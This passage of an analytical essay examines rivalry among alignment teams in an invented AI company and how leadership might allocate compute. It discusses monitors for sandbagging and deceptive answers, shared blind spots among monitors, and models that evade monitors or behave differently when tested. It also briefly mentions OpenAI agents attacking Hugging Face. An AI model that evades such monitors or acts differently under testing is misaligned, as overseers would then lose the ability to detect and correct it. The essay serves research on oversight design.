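| Cost | Visible sign | Innocent explanation | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hoarding | A team releases failed runs, code or model access late | Security rules restrict access | Whether failures come out mainly after allocation meetings |
| Duplication | Two teams run similar experiments with the same blind spot | One team is replicating the other's work | Whether the second team knew about the first experiment and changed something on purpose |
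| Lobbying | A team picks demonstrations that suit leaders or the next release | The next release needs the work | Whether the result holds on cases that someone else picks |
| Reluctance to stop | A team rewrites its success criteria after poor results | The old criteria measured the wrong thing | Whether the team will name a result that would make it stop |

### Hoarding or security

Suppose the evaluations team spends 4 units of compute on a monitor meant to detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test. It fails because the monitor learned only to recognize the wording of the tests. The training team is about to try something similar, and a warning would save it most of that compute. But the allocation meeting is three weeks away, and a failed run would weaken the evaluations team's request, so the evaluations team decides to finish its analysis before telling anyone.

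Security rules can look like rivalry from outside. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun "tenting" its projects, so that only people cleared for a project can see its code and data or discuss it. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff needed clearance even to talk about the project in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with, and OpenAI later refined them. *How useful is the information you get*, a forum post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also mentions compartmentalization inside AI companies. A training researcher who can't open the evaluations team's files may therefore be blocked by a security rule rather than by rivalry.

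A rule that protects company secrets should delay successful runs at least as much as failed ones, because a competitor would usually learn more from a success. If the evaluations team releases its successes after two weeks and its failures after nine, security is probably not the whole reason. But people generally write up their successes first, so the gap alone doesn't prove hoarding. The release dates are more informative. If most of the failures appear in the week after an allocation meeting, quarter after quarter, the team is probably holding them back until its funding is secure.

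Some records of failures are sensitive because, for example, a description of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone else evade it. The leadership should therefore compare records that contain no such details, and ask who imposed each restriction. If the evaluations team requested the restriction itself and refuses access to colleagues with the right clearance, rivalry becomes the more likely explanation.

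Secrecy can also cause duplication even when no team is hoarding. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that keeping safety research internal probably leads safety teams and outside researchers to repeat each other's work. The post is mainly about separate organizations, but tenting could have the same effect on two teams within one organization.

### Duplication with a shared blind spot

Suppose the training and evaluations teams each build a monitor for deceptive answers, and each monitor misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, only 1% of deceptive answers get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the duplication formula gives 5.5%. If both teams rely on the same AI judge and it causes all the misses, the figure stays at 10%, because the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed.

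*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much alignment techniques overlap in this way by comparing seven of them against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the techniques that are easiest to add to current models are very similar. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions threaten all three. For example, judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it, or a model might behave well in training but dangerously elsewhere.

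Representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by adjusting its internal activations, depends much less on people or AI systems judging answers correctly. Dung and Mai therefore see it as a useful complement to the others, though it too could fail if a model learned to deceive early in its training. Their comparison is exploratory and rests on reasoning about how the techniques work, since nobody has yet observed most of these failures often enough to measure a correlation.

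They also argue that research should often favour a technique that fails for different reasons from existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose the company already has a monitor that misses 10% of deceptive answers and can add only one more. The training team's new monitor would also miss 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.8 with the existing monitor's. The interpretability team's monitor would miss 30%, for unrelated reasons. If the company added the training team's monitor, 8.2% of deceptive answers would get past both monitors, compared with 3% if it added the interpretability team's. The interpretability team's monitor is therefore the better choice unless it raises far more false alarms, but it would lose if the leadership compared each monitor's accuracy separately.

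Teams with different methods can still make the same mistakes if they use similar AI tools. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve AI models and 224 problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half of the expected gain in reliability. If all three alignment teams let AI models write their experiments, a similar error could appear in all three sets of results.

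*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related problem with ten hypothetical papers, each with evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The papers may share assumptions and have passed the same biased reviewers, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent checks. The invented company's leadership should be equally careful about counting three reassuring reports as three independent pieces of evidence.

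However, the company may need two similar experiments, because one can check the other. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks of the central claim in ten alignment papers and found none. This was a small pilot in which one person did all the coding, but the upper end of its confidence interval was only 28%, which suggests that replication is uncommon in the field. A manager who cut every repeated experiment as waste could make replication even less common.

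A team that deliberately replicates an experiment knows about the original and usually changes something that might have hidden a mistake, such as the data or the judge, while a team that duplicates one by accident discovers the overlap afterwards. If the training and evaluations teams wrote down their plans before starting, the plans should show which happened.

The leadership can also measure a shared blind spot by planting faults, as the organizers of the auditing exercise did. Suppose it plants 20 faults in test models and each team misses four. If the misses were independent, the teams would share fewer than one on average. If they share three, the correlation between their misses is about 0.7, and the second team provides much less protection than its own score suggests. Twenty faults give only a rough estimate of this correlation.

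### Lobbying with demonstrations

Ten days before the meeting, the interpretability team prepares a demonstration. It has found a pattern in the model's activations that often appears when the model lies to a customer. The team tries the method on 40 conversations, shows the leadership the best three, and postpones a slower study of whether the method works on long tasks. Nothing in the demonstration is false, but the leadership has an hour to compare three teams and can remember three vivid examples more easily than a table of error rates.

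Researchers at Google have described this kind of pressure on their choice of projects. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023 and now works for an interpretability start-up, told Bloomberg that people at top laboratories may work on language models even if they are more interested in something else, because that brings compute, promotion and a share in "the glory of the big training run." The Los Angeles Times story that quoted him also reported that access to compute affected which leaders researchers aligned themselves with.

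Having an influential advocate may matter as much to a team as having a convincing demonstration. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites anonymous sources, sympathetic to OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said that when Ilya Sutskever stopped leading the team, it lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. One of them also said that the compute problems had existed from the start, when Sutskever was still there, so influence can't have been the only factor.

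In the invented company, a demonstration aimed at the next release may simply be good research. If the next model comes out in two months, a modest lie detector that works now could prevent more harm than a better one next year. Leaders also have to understand a result before they can fund it, and a few clear examples help them understand.

The leadership can test the method by asking someone outside the interpretability team to choose 40 new conversations in which the model lies. The three examples were a fair summary if the method catches 30 of the lies, but not if it catches only four. The leadership can also look at what the team does after the meeting. A team that wins 12 units for lie detection and then spends most of them on something else probably chose the demonstration to appeal to its audience, unless an early result gave it a reason to change plans.

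The evaluations team can also influence the meeting through its tests, which help decide whether the other teams' methods work. Because the evaluations team competes for the same 30 units, a harsh verdict on the interpretability team's detector could increase its own share. The students who judged their rivals' envelopes had a similar incentive and underrated them. But the detector may really be poor. One way to check is to have the evaluations team run its own monitor through the same test and publish both results, including the individual cases.

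### Changing the definition of success

In January, the interpretability team promised that its detector would catch 80% of planted lies by June, but in June it catches 45%. The team now says that detection was the wrong goal and that the method is mainly useful for helping researchers understand why a model lies. If the project ends, the team leader will lose two researchers and a line of work that made her reputation.

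She may still be right. In the dispute over DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, researchers accepted the same numbers but disagreed about whether the test had measured anything important. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) suggests why this could happen often. It argues that people use "alignment" for several technical ideals that may compete with one another. It also accepts that there is evidence that research communities are fairly insular, although this doesn't show that their aims conflict. A single test might therefore suit the training team, which wants models to behave well, but be unfair to the interpretability team, which wants to know how models work.

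The leadership can ask the team what result in the next quarter would persuade it to stop. A team with a reason to be patient should be able to name such a result. For example, it might agree to stop if researchers who use the method explain a model's lies no better than researchers who just read the transcripts. If the team says that no single result could settle the question, and repeats this after the next two poor results, the leadership has good reason to be suspicious.

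Earlier changes are also evidence of a team's motives. Researchers who revise their criteria because they have learned something should sometimes do so after a good result, such as when they discover that a high score came from a flaw in the test. If the interpretability team has changed its criteria four times in two years, always after a poor result and always to an easier standard, it was more likely protecting itself than responding to what it had learned.

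### How far the comparison with drug research holds

A drug company can usually define success before a Phase III trial begins, and regulators decide whether the result is good enough. Alignment researchers have no equivalent. Navaie points out that they have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, possibly in a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

A model that passes 3,000 random tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that handles 10 million conversations a day would fail in about 10,000 of them. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

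Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their study of automated alignment research. Their benchmarks only approximate misbehaviour after deployment, and they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked for damage only to mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. A team could therefore pass all of their tests with a method that fails in ordinary use.

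Lobbying and reluctance to stop should both be harder to control than in a drug company, because without an agreed endpoint there is more room to argue about what a result means. This is partly because alignment is a younger field than medicine. As Navaie notes, clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient either, and medicine still became more reliable by adopting common standards of evidence. Alignment researchers could agree on a few standard tests without claiming that passing them proves a model safe.

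Mistakes may also do more harm in alignment research than in drug development. When a weak drug fails in Phase III, the company mainly loses money and time. If an AI company keeps a weak monitor and relies on it, it may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose that keeping the monitor going wastes 5 units of compute, and that relying on it adds a 2% chance of an accident as bad as losing 1,000 units. The expected loss from the accident is 20 units, four times the waste.

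Drug companies also face this danger, since a harmful drug can reach patients, but a regulator reviews the evidence first. In the invented company, the leaders who funded the monitor also decide whether to trust it, and they should make those two decisions separately. A monitor that catches 45% of planted lies might be worth another three months of research, but the company shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to release a model.

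Alignment teams should find it easier than drug research teams to abandon a line of work, as DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders suggests. An alignment experiment may take weeks, whereas a drug trial can take years. Methods can also become outdated when a new model appears, which gives a team more chances to drop one without admitting that it was wrong to try it.

Several features of the field might reduce hoarding. Many alignment researchers publish their work and use the same software. Someone who moves from the evaluations team to the training team brings knowledge of failed experiments and may keep helping former colleagues. People who believe a badly aligned model could kill someone also have a reason to warn a rival team that is about to repeat a mistake.

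But none of this guarantees openness. In Navaie's pilot, only one of the ten papers met the standard for complete reporting, so published papers can leave a lot out. Publishing can also lead teams to compete to be first with a discovery. A common purpose may not prevent rivalry when people disagree about how to achieve it. A shared wish to help patients did not prevent worries about rivalry at GSK. An alignment team that considers its own method essential to preventing a catastrophe might feel obliged to lobby harder than a drug team would.

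### Dividing compute in advance

The simplest way to reduce lobbying is to fix more of the compute in advance. If the invented company fixed 91 units and left 9 for the quarterly meeting, the maximum lobbying under the contest model would fall from 20 units' worth to 6. But if the evaluations team discovered a serious fault in the second week and needed 15 more units to study it, the leadership would have only 9 to give.

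OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team shows how a fixed share can fail. According to Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether 20% over four years meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the last year. The team depended on a regular compute budget that the company reassessed every quarter. It could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused these requests. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

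The invented company could avoid the ambiguity by promising each team a stated number of units every quarter, on named chips, and publishing the allocations internally. It would still need a reserve for unexpected needs and a rule for who can use it. The rule should probably also cover compute that becomes available unexpectedly, for example when a large training run ends early, since the conglomerate's managers competed for windfalls. Otherwise, the best-connected team leader may get most of that compute.

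A fixed share could keep weak projects going, as plentiful cash seems to have done in small drug firms. The leadership could still release the share in stages to prevent this.

For the compute still open to discussion, the leadership could borrow SmithKline Beecham's method of asking for several plans per project. The interpretability team would have to say what it could do with 3, 8 or 14 units, and what it would preserve if the project closed. But four plans from each team every quarter would mean reading 48 a year, so it would make more sense to require them only for projects that need more than, say, 5 units.

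Little evidence supports this remedy. SmithKline Beecham's threefold improvement was a forecast, and no AI company appears to have published a trial of the method. Estimates of value would also be harder to check in alignment research, because a successful detector has no sales figures to compare them with.

### Deciding who judges a project, and when

The letter-carrier experiment is a good reason to have someone outside the competing teams judge the work. In the invented company, the evaluations team can't do this while it competes for the same compute. Leadership could pay for evaluations from a separate budget or bring in an outside organization. The model by Schlapp and colleagues can justify hiring an outsider, even a somewhat less accurate one.

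METR, an outside organization that tests AI systems, helped OpenAI investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who said he had been its main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. He believed the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns.

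OpenAI's research leaders denied this, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the company was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. Either way, the dispute illustrates a drawback of outside evaluation. An evaluator needs information that the company wants to protect, and the employee who provides it may later be accused of sharing too much. A written agreement on what the evaluator may see and who may answer questions would protect both sides, but it would take time to negotiate and might omit something the evaluator turns out to need.

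Outside evaluators can also share the teams' blind spots. If METR used the same AI judge as the evaluations team, its agreement would be weak evidence. Navaie proposes at least one independent attempt to disprove each major safety claim, a stronger test than asking another group to repeat the original steps.

Navaie also recommends that researchers register their hypotheses before an experiment and report all their results, with documented exceptions for dangerous information. Registration would make it harder for the interpretability team to redefine success in June, because everyone could see what it had promised in January. Readers of Navaie's own pilot, for example, can see that it used ten papers and one coder when the registered plan called for at least 30 papers and two coders.

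At the invented company, a team's plan should include a condition for stopping as well as a hypothesis. The team could change the condition freely until it saw the first results, but after that it would need approval from someone outside the three teams. A fixed condition can end a good project too early, and researchers can choose one that would almost never stop a project. Drug companies' experience supports deciding in stages, though it doesn't show which condition is right for a research method whose benefits nobody can measure. DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends time limits for exploration but has not published a comparison with projects that had no limit.

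People will still avoid stopping if they get credit only for success. DeepMind's team earned some recognition for publishing its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which suggests that alignment researchers are willing to reward a useful failure. The invented company could count such reports in promotions, but a team could then produce a long list of failures that took little effort. A better test is whether a negative result changes what somebody else does. If the training team cancels a 4-unit experiment because of the evaluations team's report on its failed monitor, the company can see the benefit.

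### Sharing rewards or merging teams

Schlapp and colleagues favour shared rewards most where results are hard to interpret, as they often are in alignment research. They also cite Ederer, who used a model and an experiment to show that when workers can freely learn from each other, individual rewards encourage them to copy successful ideas, and a firm that wants new ideas has to reward the group.

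Shared rewards can leave exceptional teams neglected, as Wyeth feared, and can also create a new reason for secrecy. Schlapp and colleagues mention a model by Campbell and others in which people working towards a common outcome hide information to keep their colleagues motivated, which leads to delays. For instance, the interpretability team might hide a breakthrough for fear that the other teams would relax.

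A larger danger for alignment teams is that the company might tie their shared reward to the wrong outcome. If all three teams received a bonus when the next model came out on time, all three would have a reason to overlook a fault, and the rivalry that might have exposed it would be gone. Paying for every fault they found would encourage them to report trivial ones. The company could wait a year and reward the teams for warnings that proved correct, but by then some researchers would have left, and a warning that led the company to prevent an accident might look like a false alarm.

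Merging the teams would remove the contest between them. The closest example is OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put its safety and research teams under one leader. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organization under a research lead. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety staff would be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases. He also said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made coordination on safety harder than ever, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

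Chen was trying to improve cooperation between safety researchers and the rest of the company, so the merger provides little evidence about rival alignment teams. A leader who is responsible for both research progress and safety after such a merger may also find it harder to delay a model that her own staff have built. No one yet knows whether the merger made OpenAI's safety work better or worse.

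Reorganizing in the other direction, by dividing one team's work among others, can leave gaps in testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders responsible for each subject all reported to its head of safety. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team now had the whole picture. If the invented company divided its evaluations team between the other two, perhaps nobody would notice that both had stopped testing for the same danger.

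If the company instead merged the training and evaluations teams and kept only one of their two monitors, the share of deceptive answers that got through would rise from 5.5% to 10%, assuming the earlier correlation of 0.5. The people who developed a training method would also be in charge of testing it. As with the Crohn's groups, it would be safer to merge only the tools, here the teams' software and records of failed experiments. The company should keep their test data and AI judges separate, since those are the most likely source of a shared blind spot.
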